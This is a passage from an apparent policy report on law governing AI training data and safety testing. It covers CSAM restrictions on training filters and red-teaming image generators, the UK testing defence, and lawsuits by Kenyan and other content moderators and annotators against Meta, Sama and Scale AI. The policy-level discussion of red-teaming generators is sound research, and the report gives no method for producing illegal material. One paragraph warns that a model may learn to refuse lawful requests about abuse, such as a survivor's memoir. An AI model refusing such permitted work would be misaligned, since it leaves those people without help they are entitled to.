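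However, the developer rarely needs answer A. A chatbot can learn to refuse from just the request and a refusal, and a filter that blocks such requests can also be trained without answer A. A short request does not usually count as illegal material in itself. But developers may lack realistic examples. Kale and colleagues warn that the prompts testers invent may not resemble what offenders type, and recommend that companies share real prompts through trusted organizations.

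The labels most at risk are probably those on lawful text about abuse. A survivor may want help writing about her childhood, or a teacher may need a lesson on online grooming. Annotators have to mark such requests as acceptable, or the model will learn to refuse the whole subject. If a vendor's lawyers banned everything that mentions children and sex, the developer would lose these labels even though no statute prohibits them. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens. Kale and colleagues focus on images and leave text to future work.

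### Why synthetic examples do not help

Developers who lack examples of threats can have a model write thousands of them, but they cannot do the same with child sexual abuse images because generating one is usually a crime too. In England and Wales it counts as making an indecent image, and Philippine, Indian and Kenyan laws cover realistic artificial images. US law protects some synthetic images in theory, but Kale and colleagues treat deliberately generating CSAM with AI as illegal, and Anderegg still faces a production charge.

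The model used to generate such material is also a legal problem. The UK government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) describes a new offence of adapting, possessing or supplying an AI model optimized to create CSAM, with a maximum sentence of five years. It says the offence targets offenders and will not criminalize AI developers. But a developer that deliberately adapted a model to produce training examples for a filter would come very close to the conduct described in the offence.

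Using a model to label the images spares annotators from looking at them, but it doesn't solve the legal problem either. The files still have to be stored on somebody's server, and the laws punish possession whether or not anyone looks at them.

Illegal material can still get into training data without a label. Kale and colleagues note that researchers found CSAM in datasets that developers had scraped from the internet with little cleaning and used to train popular models. Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says* reports a more serious allegation from a proposed class action, that xAI reuses illegal images from its chatbot Grok as training data. No court has ruled on that allegation. The accidental cases alone show that a developer can unknowingly train an image generator on CSAM, even though it cannot lawfully assemble the same images to train a filter against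 it.

### What developers do instead

Developers have several lawful substitutes, each with a gap.

The simplest method is hash matching, in which a developer compares the files in its dataset with a list of known abuse images before training and removes any matches. This works well for old material but cannot recognize new images, including freshly generated ones. Martin (2026), in *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules*, reports that rules from the British regulator Ofcom would require large platforms to detect CSAM that has no hash, though only in content that users share publicly. The rules would take effect in February 2027 if Parliament approves them.

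A platform needs a trained filter, or classifier, to detect new images. The classifier has to be trained on real examples, so most developers must get one from an organization with lawful access to them. No public benchmark exists for comparing these classifiers, so a developer that licenses one has to trust the error rate the supplier reports or wait to see what the classifier misses in use.

Developers can also remove adult sexual material from an image generator's training data, in the hope that the model will then be unable to combine sexual content with ordinary pictures of children. To study this without illegal material, Kale and colleagues trained image models on separate pictures of people with blonde hair and people wearing glasses. The models could generate blonde people wearing glasses, although the training data contained no such picture. Kale and colleagues also cite an experiment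 by Cretu and colleagues, who used glasses as a stand-in for nudity. A model could still generate children wearing glasses after the researchers had removed 94% of the pictures of children. A filter that misses a small share of the material may therefore achieve little, and nobody has established how thorough it must be.

Both experiments use lawful concepts as proxies for the illegal one, as developers also do in red teaming. A model that fails a proxy test clearly needs work, but a pass is harder to interpret because the model may respond differently to the real subject. Checking would require the illegal test that the proxy was meant to avoid.

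Finally, a developer can work with a hotline or the police, which may give it controlled access to real material. This is the best substitute when training and checking a filter. It is less useful for testing a generator, because US hotlines are allowed to hold CSAM but not to generate it. The police are allowed to do both, but Kale and colleagues say the police may lack the money or technical expertise.

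These substitutes make the legal limit less severe than it appears from the access table. Hotlines and police forces hold labelled abuse images, and developers can use detectors trained on them. The law restricts developers more when they try to find out what a generator will do.

### Legal risk and testing

When red teamers test whether a model will generate CSAM, a successful attempt is itself an offence. The Internet Watch Foundation, the British hotline for reporting such material, welcomed a change in the law and warned that testers could commit an offence by inadvertently creating an illegal image while checking a product's safeguards (IWF, 2025).

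Stanford's *New Report on AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, published in 2025, found that legal risk is hindering this kind of red teaming at mainstream AI companies. The study drew on 52 interviews from mid-2024 to early 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *Addressing AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*. The interviews covered platforms, schools, police, legislators and victims, so only some could have been with people who build models. Companies also have an interest in blaming the law when they don't run tests they would prefer to skip. But the finding is consistent with the statutes, and Kale and colleagues also report that developers either test proxies or avoid the subject.

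Legal risk extends beyond testing. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (2026) examines whether providers could be liable for what their users generate, and concludes that developers, researchers and company representatives can all face legal risk. Whether they are liable may depend on the type of image, the company's moderation policies and the model's intended purpose. The risk here reaches people at the developer's headquarters, whereas for adult material it falls mostly on vendors in labelling countries.

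None of this shows how much worse the resulting models are. Measuring that would require comparing models that developers had tested directly with models they had tested only by proxy, and counting the illegal images each produced. That comparison is very hard to make under the laws that restrict direct testing.

### The British testing defence

The United Kingdom has legislated for an exception called the testing defence. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the government's AI Security Institute (AISI) says that companies have had to rely on "indirect and imperfect methods" because they cannot test for CSAM directly. Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets ministers make regulations that give authorized testers a defence to certain crimes. A company that generates an illegal image without prior authorization gets no protection, even if it was testing.

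The Act doesn't restrict the defence to particular kinds of organization. The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* names AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as possible testers, and AISI expects the government to authorize only a small number. Civil servants could qualify too, according to the government's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum* of November 2025. Ministers can attach conditions, charge fees to recover their costs, and withdraw an authorization. They can also make breaching the conditions a crime punishable by a fine.

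The list of offences covers all parts of the UK. It includes making or possessing CSAM, possessing a CSAM image generator or written guidance on abuse, and creating or sharing intimate images of adults without consent. It also covers extreme pornography. Because the list includes publishing obscene articles and sending indecent messages, the defence could extend to tests of chatbots as well as image generators. The list omits the new offence concerning tools that make fake intimate images of adults, which Mai and colleagues locate in section 66I of the Sexual Offences Act, but ministers can add it by regulation.

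The defence covers activities "in the course of, or in connection with" testing whether a technology can create prohibited material. An employee who looks at a model's outputs and records which ones are illegal would probably be covered, if the regulations protect an authorized organization's staff. Keeping those outputs to train a filter is a different purpose, and the Act doesn't mention training. A developer may therefore learn that its safeguards fail without getting any data to repair them. It could still try to repair them by other means and then test them again, and it cannot lawfully do such testing now.

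Nobody can use the defence yet. Section 111 came into force on 29 June 2026, but it only gives ministers the power to make regulations, which both Houses of Parliament must approve. In November 2026 Mai and colleagues, several of whom work at AISI, described the defence as "not yet operational".

Child-protection groups broadly support the scheme, but some want it to go further. Digital Watch's *UK moves to curb AI-generated child abuse imagery with pre-release testing* reports that Rani Govender of the children's charity NSPCC welcomed the reform but said testing should be mandatory. Her objection seems strong, because the Act lets a careless developer choose not to apply.

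### Could it cover an annotator in Manila?

Suppose ministers authorize a London developer to test its image generator, and the developer wants a vendor in Manila to review 5,000 outputs. Section 111 does not specify where a tester must be, so ministers could in principle authorize the vendor as well, and then neither company would commit an offence under British law.

The annotators would still be under Philippine law. Republic Act 11930 punishes possessing or deliberately accessing child sexual abuse material, and a British minister cannot suspend it. The vendor would need permission from the Philippine authorities, just as a vendor in India or Kenya would need permission from the authorities there. No such permission seems to be available. The British government would also struggle to inspect an office in Manila or enforce its conditions there.

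The defence will probably keep this work in the client country, in the hands of a few vetted people. That would protect annotators abroad from a serious legal risk, but somebody in Britain would have to look at the images and face the risk of trauma that reviewers elsewhere already face.

### Should the United States copy it?

The US has no comparable exemption, although it is home to most of the largest developers. In *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, published by Tech Policy Press, Riana Pfefferkorn, a co-author of the Stanford study, argues that companies should have every encouragement to make the major models safe because tens of millions of people use them every day. Pfefferkorn proposes a federal safe harbour that would protect companies from prosecution for testing their own models. Kale and colleagues want a more restricted system,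 in which vetted institutions would carry out the tests in secure conditions.

OpenAI's *Child Protection Blueprint* asks state legislatures for a safe harbour for good-faith work to prevent CSAM. State laws alone would leave a large gap, because a state cannot stop a federal prosecutor from bringing charges. A federal safe harbour would still leave people open to state charges unless Congress also overrode state law.

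The main objection is that a successful test creates the material the law exists to prevent. The image might resemble a real child, somebody may have to look at it, and it could leak. Offenders might also claim to be testers. The appeals court noted that Anderegg's résumé described him as a software engineer with a background in AI models, and a defendant like him could try to invoke a loose good-faith defence. A safe harbour could also help companies more than children if it let companies cite their tests when victims sued but did not require them to test.

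Prior authorization deals fairly well with people who pose as testers, since anyone without a licence would have no defence. Strict storage rules would reduce the risk of leaks, and Congress could limit the protection to criminal charges so that victims could still sue. But requiring authorization delays testing. The British government announced its scheme in November 2025, and a year later no company had been able to run a test under it.

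On balance, the case for a narrow American scheme to license testing looks strong. Offenders can already try to make these models produce illegal images, and they may know more than the developers about where the safeguards fail. But the licence would not cover training, so American developers would still depend on hotlines and the police for labelled images.

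## What employment law, courts and regulators require of those who assign disturbing work

Watching a video of a murder at work is usually lawful, even if it gives the viewer nightmares for years. Laws on obscenity and child sexual abuse material do not cover it, so any limit on assigning it has to come from employment law. Employment statutes seldom mention content, but they require employers to take care of their staff, so a video matters only because watching it can make someone ill.

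### How a safety duty applies to a queue of videos

Most countries place a general duty on employers to keep work safe. Kenya's Occupational Safety and Health Act of 2007 places it on whoever controls the workplace, and leaves that person to identify the hazards. If the hazard is a queue of violent videos, the employer could use software to remove the videos that need no human judgment and show the rest blurred and silent. Managers could cap the hours anyone spends on the queue, or move people to other tasks. The employer could also leave the queue unchanged and provide counselling, which is probably the cheapest option and the least protective.

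A worker who falls ill can claim from an injury scheme or sue for negligence. To prove negligence, she generally has to show that the employer could have foreseen a psychiatric injury and that its failure to take reasonable precautions made her ill. Foreseeability is fairly easy to prove when distressing material is the whole job. In *Kozarov v Victoria* (2022), the High Court of Australia ruled for a solicitor who developed post-traumatic stress disorder while working on sexual offence cases. The nature of the work had put her employer on notice of the risk, and a move to other duties would have stopped her from getting worse. A court that applied this reasoning to annotation would probably expect vendors to rotate their staff. Each annotator would then label fewer assault videos, but a vendor could still label all the videos by using a larger team.

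Contractors have much weaker claims, and CIPIT's *AI and the African Gig Economy*, a study from Strathmore University in Nairobi, finds that Kenyan annotators are still contractors. Courts can look beyond a contract's wording to who sets the hours, supplies the tools and can end the work, but only if an annotator brings a case. The safety statute is also hard to apply to an annotator's home, which the platform doesn't control. If two people in Nairobi labeled the same video, one at home for a platform and the other in a vendor's office, only the one in the office would have a reasonable claim.

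Even the office worker has to decide whom to sue. The vendor signed her contract and pays her, but the client usually chooses the videos, writes the rules and sets the targets. If only the vendor is liable, the client has little financial reason to change what it assigns. Most of the Kenyan litigation has been about this problem.

### The Facebook moderators' two suits

Daniel Motaung, a South African who moderated Facebook posts for Sama in Nairobi, sued Sama and Meta on 10 May 2022. According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta & Sama lawsuit (re poor working conditions & human trafficking, Kenya)*, he alleges that misleading job advertisements lured people into the work, that this amounted to human trafficking, and that Sama fired him after he tried to form a union. He wants compensation, an independent human rights audit of the office, and for moderators to get the same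 health care and pay scale as Meta's own staff. Sama says it dismissed him for bullying colleagues. Meta says it never employed him.

A second group of moderators sued in March 2023, when Sama was ending its moderation work and had announced 260 redundancies. They allege that the redundancies were retaliation for Motaung's suit and that Meta told its new vendor, Majorel, not to hire them. Forty-three people began the case and others joined later; sources put the total between 183 and 186. Both suits are about moderating posts, and the claimants do not say they labelled data for an AI model.

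Meta first argued that Kenyan courts had no power over an American company and its Irish subsidiary. In February 2023 a judge declined to remove Meta from Motaung's case. Kenya Law's *Arendse & 182 others v Meta Platforms, Inc & 3 others* (2023), an April ruling in the second case, explains that the court was not satisfied that it had jurisdiction over Meta, because Motaung had not obtained permission to serve court papers abroad, but gave him a chance to correct this. Many reports overstated the February decision as a ruling that Meta could be sued in Kenya. Motaung got permission in January 2024, according to Nothias (2026) in *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts*.

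The April ruling went against Meta more clearly. Judge Mathews Nduma held that the labour court could hear the second case because the alleged wrongs took place in Kenya. He also held that workers can bring a rights claim against a company that controls them even if they have no contract with it. Meta appealed and lost in September 2024, according to The Citizen's *Court of Appeal rules Facebook owner can be sued in Kenyan courts*. It then planned to appeal to the Supreme Court, but Nation.Africa's *Kenyan judge declines to suspend case against Facebook* reports that Nduma refused to pause the case for that appeal.

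A suit in another court suggests that merely having a moderation office in a country can be a legal risk for the client. Two Ethiopians and a Kenyan rights group accuse Meta of amplifying hate speech during the war in Tigray. None of them moderated content for Meta. Gathimba (2026), in *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*, explains that the High Court accepted the case because Facebook had a content review centre in Nairobi when they filed it. A cautious client might therefore keep such offices out of countries where it doesn't want to face lawsuits of any kind, which would move the work for reasons unrelated to what the workers see.

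### An interim ruling that lasted fifteen months

On 2 June 2023 another labour judge, Byram Ongaya, gave the moderators nearly everything they had asked for pending trial. In Kenya Law's *Arendse & 42 others v Meta Platforms, Inc & 3 others* (2023), he found that Meta was their principal employer and Sama its agent. One moderator had testified that Meta controlled the software, standards, staffing numbers and pay. Ongaya also found the work "inherently hazardous" and ordered the companies to provide proper psychiatric care instead of "wellness counselling". Foxglove (2023), a British group that supports the claimants, pointed out that by the same reasoning, OpenAI could be the true employer of moderators it hires through vendors.

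None of Ongaya's orders limited which videos the companies could assign, or how many. The moderators hadn't asked for such limits. They wanted to keep their jobs, so he extended their contracts and barred the companies from dismissing them, which kept the moderators in work he had just called hazardous. In The Citizen's *PTSD, depression and anxiety*, the claimants say they needed the money, and that the work was important because it kept such material away from children and from the families of the dead.

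Judge Ongaya stopped Meta from giving the moderation work to Majorel while the moderators were without jobs. Majorel's lawyer later complained that the order had prevented the firm from moderating content and affected its business in 25 other countries. The order is probably the closest a Kenyan court has come to halting moderation, and Ongaya made it because of the dismissals.

Three Court of Appeal judges set aside the whole 2023 ruling on 20 September 2024, holding that Ongaya had decided disputed facts before hearing the evidence (*Samasource EPZ Limited t/a Sama v Meta Platforms, Incorporated & 186 others*, Kenya Law, 2024). Whether moderation was safe and whether Meta was the employer remain open questions for the trial. Some later accounts, including Nothias's, describe the 2023 findings without mentioning that they no longer stand.

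The appeal decision also cancelled a less noticed order requiring Kenyan government agencies to review how safety law protects digital workers and to report back. The review might have led to an exposure limit. Mediation also failed in 2023.

### The psychiatric evidence

The medical evidence before Ongaya was thin. The Court of Appeal noted an allegation that the moderators had produced only one medical report, about insomnia. The psychiatrist had linked the insomnia to changing sleeping hours and recommended day shifts, which suggests the rota was at least part of the problem.

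CNN's *Facebook inflicted 'lifelong trauma' on Kenyan content moderators, campaigners say* (2024) reports that Ian Kanyanya, head of mental health services at Kenyatta National Hospital, diagnosed more than 140 of the moderators with PTSD and other conditions. Their lawyers filed the diagnoses in court on 4 December 2024. According to News Central's *Former Facebook Moderators in Kenya Sue Over Mental Health*, he examined them about a year after they stopped moderating and found many still in a "precarious emotional state". The Standard's *The human cost of keeping social media clean* adds that at least 40 were misusing alcohol, drugs or medication.

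Kanyanya diagnosed 140 of the 186 claimants, or 75%, which is high enough to take seriously even if all the others were healthy. But he examined people who had already joined a lawsuit, and the published accounts mention no comparison group and no assessment from before the job. Some of the claimants were refugees from war, and many faced unemployment and the loss of their right to stay in Kenya. It is therefore hard to say how much of their illness came from the videos.

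A court could still award damages on this evidence, because a claimant only has to prove that the work probably made her ill. Setting an exposure limit, such as two hours of graphic violence a day, would be harder. That requires some evidence of how harm rises with exposure and which material does the most damage, and the accounts of Kanyanya's work contain neither.

The raw data for such a study may exist. One moderator testified that she had to handle 500 to 1,000 items a day and watched the first and last 15 seconds of each video. Watching 1,000 videos this way would take more than eight hours. The claimants say that Meta's software recorded every decision and the time spent on it. If so, a researcher with access to those logs could compare the health of people who saw very different amounts of violence.

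Nduma was due to rule in both moderators' cases on 12 February 2026, but Capital FM (2026) reports that he postponed the rulings without giving a new date. He seems to have issued neither by early December. More than four years after Motaung sued, no Kenyan court has held a full trial on who employed the moderators or what made them ill.

### A claim by people who labelled AI data

*30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* (Muthoni, 2026) reports a newer suit that bears more directly on AI training. The article calls the claimants moderators, but much of the work they describe is annotation. One claimant, code-named MAE, says he classified, transcribed and labelled images and audio for Meta through Sama, and later worked on footage from Meta's smart glasses. The claimants also filed what appears to be a manual for training an AI system to give helpful answers.

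MAE says that on his first day his queue contained only sexual content, which wasn't in his job description. He says that when he protested, he received a non-disclosure agreement to sign. He also alleges that some of the sexual and violent material involved children between 13 and 18, which could be a matter for the criminal courts. These allegations are untested, but if his account of the first day is right, a vendor assigned an annotator a full day of sexual material he had not agreed to see, and neither obscenity law nor employment law prevented it.

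The claimants want the court to void the non-disclosure agreements and award each claimant 100 million shillings, about $775,000. The reported total of 3.6 billion shillings would mean 36 claimants, not 30. Voiding the agreements might matter more than the money to anyone trying to find out what annotators label.

One document in the case sets something like an exposure limit, in the form of a seven-hour work schedule with 46 minutes for breaks and 28 minutes for wellbeing. By January 2026 the working time was to rise to eight hours and 26 minutes, with the break cut to half an hour. The company had apparently set these limits itself, so it could change them.

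### Kenya's outsourcing bill

The Kenyan parliament could decide who is liable before the courts do. Critics of the Business Laws (Amendment) Bill 2024, a Senate measure, say it would make the outsourcing firm alone liable for its workers' claims. On that reading, moderators could sue Sama but not Meta. Kipruto reports in *How a new bill could deny gig workers employee protections* that gig workers want the government to amend three clauses that they say favour foreign investors over local workers.

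The case for the bill is mainly about jobs. If a foreign client is held responsible for a vendor's staff as though it had hired them, it may take its business to a country where it wouldn't be. This is a real concern, since Sama alone planned to lay off 1,108 people after losing Meta's work (Capital FM, *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit*, 2026). Gathimba argues that the government wants outsourcing jobs so much that it has effectively sided with Meta.

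The bill's opponents have the better argument on safety. A vendor that pays for all the harm can charge more or turn the job down, but it usually cannot change what the client sends. The bill could therefore make vendors more cautious about disturbing content while giving clients less reason to filter it.

The bill does not seem to have become law. In December 2024, Parliament passed a different Business Laws (Amendment) Act, best known for raising the minimum capital of banks. The shared name may be why CIPIT's study lists the bill as an Act. *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators* (Ngugi, 2026) reports that The Oversight Lab, a human rights group, by contrast wants compensation for data workers and tighter regulation of outsourcing.

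### India and the Philippines

India's four labour codes came into force on 21 November 2025. The safety code gives employers a general duty to keep workplaces free of hazards. It also sets exposure limits, but Singh points out that these apply only to chemical, toxic or physical manufacturing processes. An inspector therefore has no limit to enforce on the number of murder videos an annotator watches. The social security code recognises gig and platform workers for the first time. Singh thinks this may do annotators more harm than good, because it makes their status as contractors look normal.

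India's constitution may offer moderators some protection. In *Sukdeb Saha* (2025), the Indian Supreme Court held that the constitutional right to life includes mental health, and Singh argues that courts must now read this into labour law. That seems optimistic, since the case concerned educational institutions and didn't involve an employer. New rules from February 2026 may make moderators' work harder, because they require platforms to take down unlawful content faster, and Singh expects higher quotas as a result. In *Content Moderation and Mental Well-Being in India and Kenya*, Vyas and Osiki similarly conclude that the law in both countries provides general safeguards but nothing specific on the psychological risks of this work.

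The Philippine safety law of 2018 gives workers a right to refuse dangerous work, but only if the labour department finds an imminent danger. That test would be hard to apply to an illness that develops over months of labelling. A mental health law from the same year requires employers to have a workplace mental health policy. Philippine rules on contracting can make a client the legal employer when a vendor merely supplies labour. But the labour department said in 2017 that its main order on contracting does not cover business process outsourcing, the industry that employs most office-based moderators and annotators.

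### Spain and the United States

In January 2024 a Barcelona court classified a Facebook moderator's mental illness as a work accident. He worked for a subcontractor and had been on sick leave. Spanish law treats an illness as a work accident if the job was its only cause, and the court found that it was. The classification generally brings higher sick pay. The ruling did not require the subcontractor to change the work, although a series of such rulings might lead insurers to ask questions about it.

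American safety law gives moderators limited help because its general duty covers hazards likely to cause death or "serious physical harm". Moderators there got further by suing. In 2020, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *'They should care about us'*, Facebook settled with a group of about 11,250 moderators for $52 million. It also agreed to introduce tools that mute videos and show them in black and white by default. Those changes affected how moderators saw the material but didn't reduce the number of videos.

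In January 2025 a group of annotators brought a similar claim against Scale AI in a federal court in California, over psychological harm from writing and reviewing violent and abusive prompts. Other suits accuse Scale AI and its competitor Surge AI of misclassifying annotators as contractors. California law presumes that a worker is an employee unless the company proves, among other things, that the work is outside its usual business, which will be hard for a company whose business is labelling data. But a win on this point would mostly bring annotators better pay and benefits, and would not restrict the prompts they work on. The US Department of Labor also investigated Scale AI's pay practices, but dropped the inquiry in May 2025.

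### International rules and union protocols

European Union countries had until 2 December 2026 to write the EU Platform Work Directive into national law. If a platform directs and controls its workers, the directive presumes they are employees unless the platform proves otherwise. Platforms also have to disclose how their software assigns tasks, which could help an annotator find out why she keeps getting violent images. CIPIT notes that people must oversee important automated decisions, such as suspending an account. The directive also requires platforms to assess psychosocial risks, but only those from automated management. It covers only work done in the EU, so it doesn't protect an annotator in Nairobi who labels for a client in Paris.

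The International Labour Organization's new platform work convention could cover more annotators than the directive if countries with many annotators ratify it. ILO conventions normally take effect a year after the second ratification. The unfinished companion recommendation would have been a natural place for an exposure limit.

IHRB's *Content moderation is a new factory floor of exploitation* (2025) argues that moderators' conditions already breach an older ILO convention on violence and harassment at work. The convention has applied in the Philippines since February 2025, but Kenya and the United States had not ratified it when the article appeared. The convention deals mainly with how people treat one another at work, so a court might not accept that showing someone a violent video as part of their job counts as violence against them.

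Unions have been more specific. In June 2025 UNI Global Union, an international federation of service unions, published protocols for moderation work, which bind only the companies that agree to them. They call for limits on daily exposure to traumatic material, realistic quotas, and mental health care that continues for at least two years after the job ends. Workers for Meta, ByteDance and OpenAI had formed a moderators' union in Kenya in May 2023, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Kenya*.

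| Rule | Who has to follow it | Limit on exposure to disturbing content |
|---|---|---|
| Kenya's safety act (2007) | Whoever controls a workplace | None stated, only a general duty |
| Kenyan interim orders (June 2023) | Nobody since September 2024 | None; ordered psychiatric care |
| India's safety code (in force 2025) | Employers | None; its exposure limits cover chemical and physical hazards |
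| Philippine safety law (2018) | Employers | None stated; refusal only in imminent danger |
| Barcelona ruling (2024) | The parties | None; work-injury benefits |
| Facebook's US settlement (2020) | Facebook | No cap; muted and black-and-white viewing |
| EU Platform Work Directive (2024) | Platforms with workers in the EU | None; covers risks from automated management |
| ILO platform work convention (2026) | Countries that ratify it | None stated, only a general guarantee |
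| UNI protocols (2025) | Companies that agree to them | Yes, a limit on daily exposure |

### Has any court banned a type of content?

No court in these cases has barred a company from assigning a type of content, and most claimants have not asked for such a ban. They want money, treatment, equal pay, their jobs back or the freedom to talk. Regulators could limit exposure to disturbing content without waiting for a trial, but they seem to have taken little interest, apart from Colombia's inquiry into the vendor Teleperformance.

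Large enough compensation can still discourage a company from assigning the worst material. The American settlement came to about $4,600 per moderator before legal fees, or just over $1 an hour for someone who had moderated for two years (around 4,000 hours). The Kenyan moderators say their counterparts in Europe and the United States earned $18 to $20 an hour, so adding about $1 would hardly change what a company assigns.

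The Kenyan claims are much larger. The Citizen reports that the second group wants 30 million shillings each, about $232,000, plus a year's pay. Over the same 4,000 hours, the $232,000 comes to $58 an hour, for work that they say paid $2.20. For 186 people, it comes to about $43 million. ABC News' *Facebook loses jurisdiction appeal in Kenyan court* gives a total of $1.6 billion, which is hard to reconcile with the individual claims and may come from the hate speech case, where Nothias mentions a fund of 1.6 billion. If a court awarded anything close to the full amount, few clients would send violent videos to a Nairobi office again.

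If a Kenyan court made an award against Meta, other clients would still need labels, but they would have a reason to use home-based contractors, who have more trouble suing, or vendors in countries where nobody has won such a case. The award would also make AI labelling more attractive, because companies that use a model to label the videos have fewer injured workers to compensate. A large award could therefore end much of this work in Nairobi without removing any of the videos from the training data.

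## Contracts that ended, shrank or moved because of the content

Courts have not stopped companies from assigning disturbing material, but vendors and clients have sometimes ended such work themselves. Four cases became public between 2022 and 2026, and each decision could have been due to the law of the labelling country or the client country, concern for the workers, bad publicity or ordinary commercial calculation. The companies' explanations are weak evidence, since a vendor that quits over a newspaper story would rather cite its staff or its strategy. A company's other decisions in the same months are often more informative. For example, a vendor that gave up one job because it was harming people would be expected to give up its other harmful jobs too.

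### Sama and OpenAI, 2021 to 2022

Perrigo (2023) reported the first case in TIME magazine, drawing on internal documents and interviews with four Sama employees. In late 2021 OpenAI signed three contracts, worth about $200,000 in total, for Sama to label written descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. About three dozen workers in Nairobi worked in three teams, one for each subject, and read passages of 100 to well over 1,000 words. OpenAI used the labels to train a filter that it later built into ChatGPT, and to help remove such text from training data.

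All four employees said the work had scarred them mentally, and that counselling was rare and unhelpful. Sama said licensed therapists were available at any time. OpenAI said it had understood that workers could opt out without penalty and that their exposure to explicit content would be limited. It apparently believed these private welfare rules were in force, but one employee described reading disturbing passages all week. Such rules do little to protect workers if the client doesn't check that they are followed.

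In February 2022 Sama began a separate pilot, collecting sexual and violent images for OpenAI. It delivered a sample of 1,400 images, for which OpenAI paid $787.50. Some of the images were illegal under US law. According to a billing document that Perrigo saw, the batch included images in the category that OpenAI used for child sexual abuse. Within weeks Sama cancelled the pilot and all three text contracts, eight months early.

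Sama said its agreement to collect images had not mentioned illegal content, and that OpenAI sent "additional instructions" naming some illegal categories after the work had begun. Staff in East Africa alerted Sama's executives, who stopped the pilot at once and gave notice that they would end the company's other work for OpenAI. Sama also dismissed the people who had accepted the request without proper vetting. OpenAI called it a miscommunication. It said it never wanted images of child sexual abuse and told Sama so as soon as it heard about the problem. It also said it had not opened the files, so it could not confirm what was in them.

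The workers heard two other reasons. At a meeting in late February, managers told them that Sama didn't want to expose its employees to such content again. All four of Perrigo's interviewees also said they were told the cause was TIME's 14 February exposé of Sama's moderation work for Facebook. Three days after it appeared, Sama's chief executive, Wendy Gonzalez, wrote to senior colleagues that they would be "winding down the OpenAI work". A Lufthansa subsidiary dropped Sama after the same article.

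The law is a good explanation for the end of the image pilot, because Sama has its headquarters in San Francisco and American law on these images applied to it directly. It doesn't explain why Sama also ended the text work, which nobody suggested was illegal, when it could have cancelled the pilot alone. Perrigo attributes the cancellation to the traumatic nature of the work, but that is hard to reconcile with Sama's Facebook moderators watching executions for another year. The Facebook contract was worth $3.9 million in 2022, nearly twenty times as much as OpenAI's. Sama most likely ended the pilot because of the law and the rest because of bad press, and found the decision easy because the contracts were small.

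Perrigo cites American law. Sama spoke of illegal categories without naming a country, and neither company mentioned Kenyan law, although Kenya also bans images of child sexual abuse. This case is therefore poor evidence that the law where annotators work determines what they label.

### What a cap on exposure would have cost

The figures from this case can be used to estimate how a welfare rule affects the price of a label. OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour, or $112.50 for a nine-hour shift. Three employees said they had to label 150 to 250 passages per shift, while Sama said the number was 70. Each label cost $0.45 at 250 passages per shift and $1.61 at 70.

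OpenAI put the value of the partnership at about $150,000, which would buy 12,000 hours of work. That is enough for about 93,000 labels at the pace Sama gave, or 333,000 at the fastest pace the workers described. Perrigo reports that OpenAI sent tens of thousands of passages, which fits Sama's figure better, unless several people labelled each passage.

A hypothetical Kenyan rule could have capped exposure to such text at four paid hours in each nine-hour shift. If Sama had then billed OpenAI for the other five hours at the full rate, each label would have cost 9/4, or 2.25, times as much.

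| Passages per full shift | Price per label, no cap | Price per label, hypothetical cap |
|---|---|---|
| 250 (workers' upper figure) | $0.45 | $1.01 |
| 70 (Sama's figure) | $1.61 | $3.62 |

The full order, priced at $200,000, would have cost $450,000. OpenAI could have afforded the extra $250,000, since in January 2023 it was reportedly in talks that would value it at $29 billion. If it had kept the budget at $200,000, it would have received 44% of the labels.

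The actual increase would probably have been smaller. The workers said they took home at most $2 of the $12.50, and Sama could have charged clients less for idle hours than for working ones. If it had billed idle hours at $2, the cheapest label would have cost 54 cents instead of $1.01. Annotators could also have spent those hours on harmless work for another client. But Sama would have needed about 81 annotators instead of 36 to meet the same deadline, so more people would have read something disturbing.

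Sama's decision to quit had a much larger effect than such a cap would have, because it ended all supply from that vendor.

### Sama gives up moderation and text, 2023

On 10 January 2023 Sama announced that it would leave content moderation and natural language processing (work on text and speech) by March. TIME reported that about 3% of Sama's staff would lose their jobs. Sama blamed the "current economic climate" and said it wanted to concentrate on computer vision (labelling images and video). On its website's *Ethical AI* page, Sama puts moderation at less than 4% of its business and calls the exit a strategic decision.

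The economic explanation is incomplete. Sama also told Perrigo that it had spent the past year helping clients move this work. If so, the exit began in early 2022, around the time of the TIME exposé and long before the announcement. Cori Crider of Foxglove, which supports the moderators' lawsuit, accused Meta of ending the contract because the moderators were organizing. Meta said it respected Sama's decision.

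Kenyan law may have played a part through the courts. Daniel Motaung's suit was pending, and a hearing on whether it could proceed against Meta was less than a month away. A vendor in that position might well decide that 4% of its business wasn't worth the legal bills, although Sama did not give this as a reason at the time. TIME (2026) reported on 9 November that Sama was going into liquidation and had cited lawsuits in a letter to creditors. This is the best sign in the four cases that litigation can put a vendor out of business. But a failing company has an obvious reason to blame the people suing it, and Sama had also lost Meta's work seven months earlier.

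Sama chose which work to drop by the type of data, not by how disturbing it was. The new policy would have ruled out a harmless job like ranking two answers about a business plan, but Sama could still accept any picture or video. Some of the labelling it kept was harmless, such as positioning bunny ears in augmented reality filters, according to a Financial Times report that Business & Human Rights Resource Centre summarizes. Three years later, Sama's annotators were labelling video of strangers undressing.

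The exit from language work doesn't seem to have lasted either. In April 2026, Techweez (2026) described Sama's Nairobi staff as reviewing recorded conversations so that AI systems could learn to understand speech. An article from The Kenya Wall Street, reproduced by Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, describes the Meta contract that ended that month as being for "content moderation and data annotation". The wording may be loose, but if it is accurate, Sama had returned to content moderation, which it left in 2023.

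### Teleperformance withdraws a pledge, 2022 to 2023

Teleperformance, a French outsourcing company with more than 410,000 employees, made a broader promise than Sama's and withdrew it after four months. In October 2022, TIME and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported that Teleperformance's moderators in Colombia earned as little as $10 a day for checking TikTok videos. They regularly had to watch murders and sexual violence, and those who tried to form a union faced intimidation and threats.

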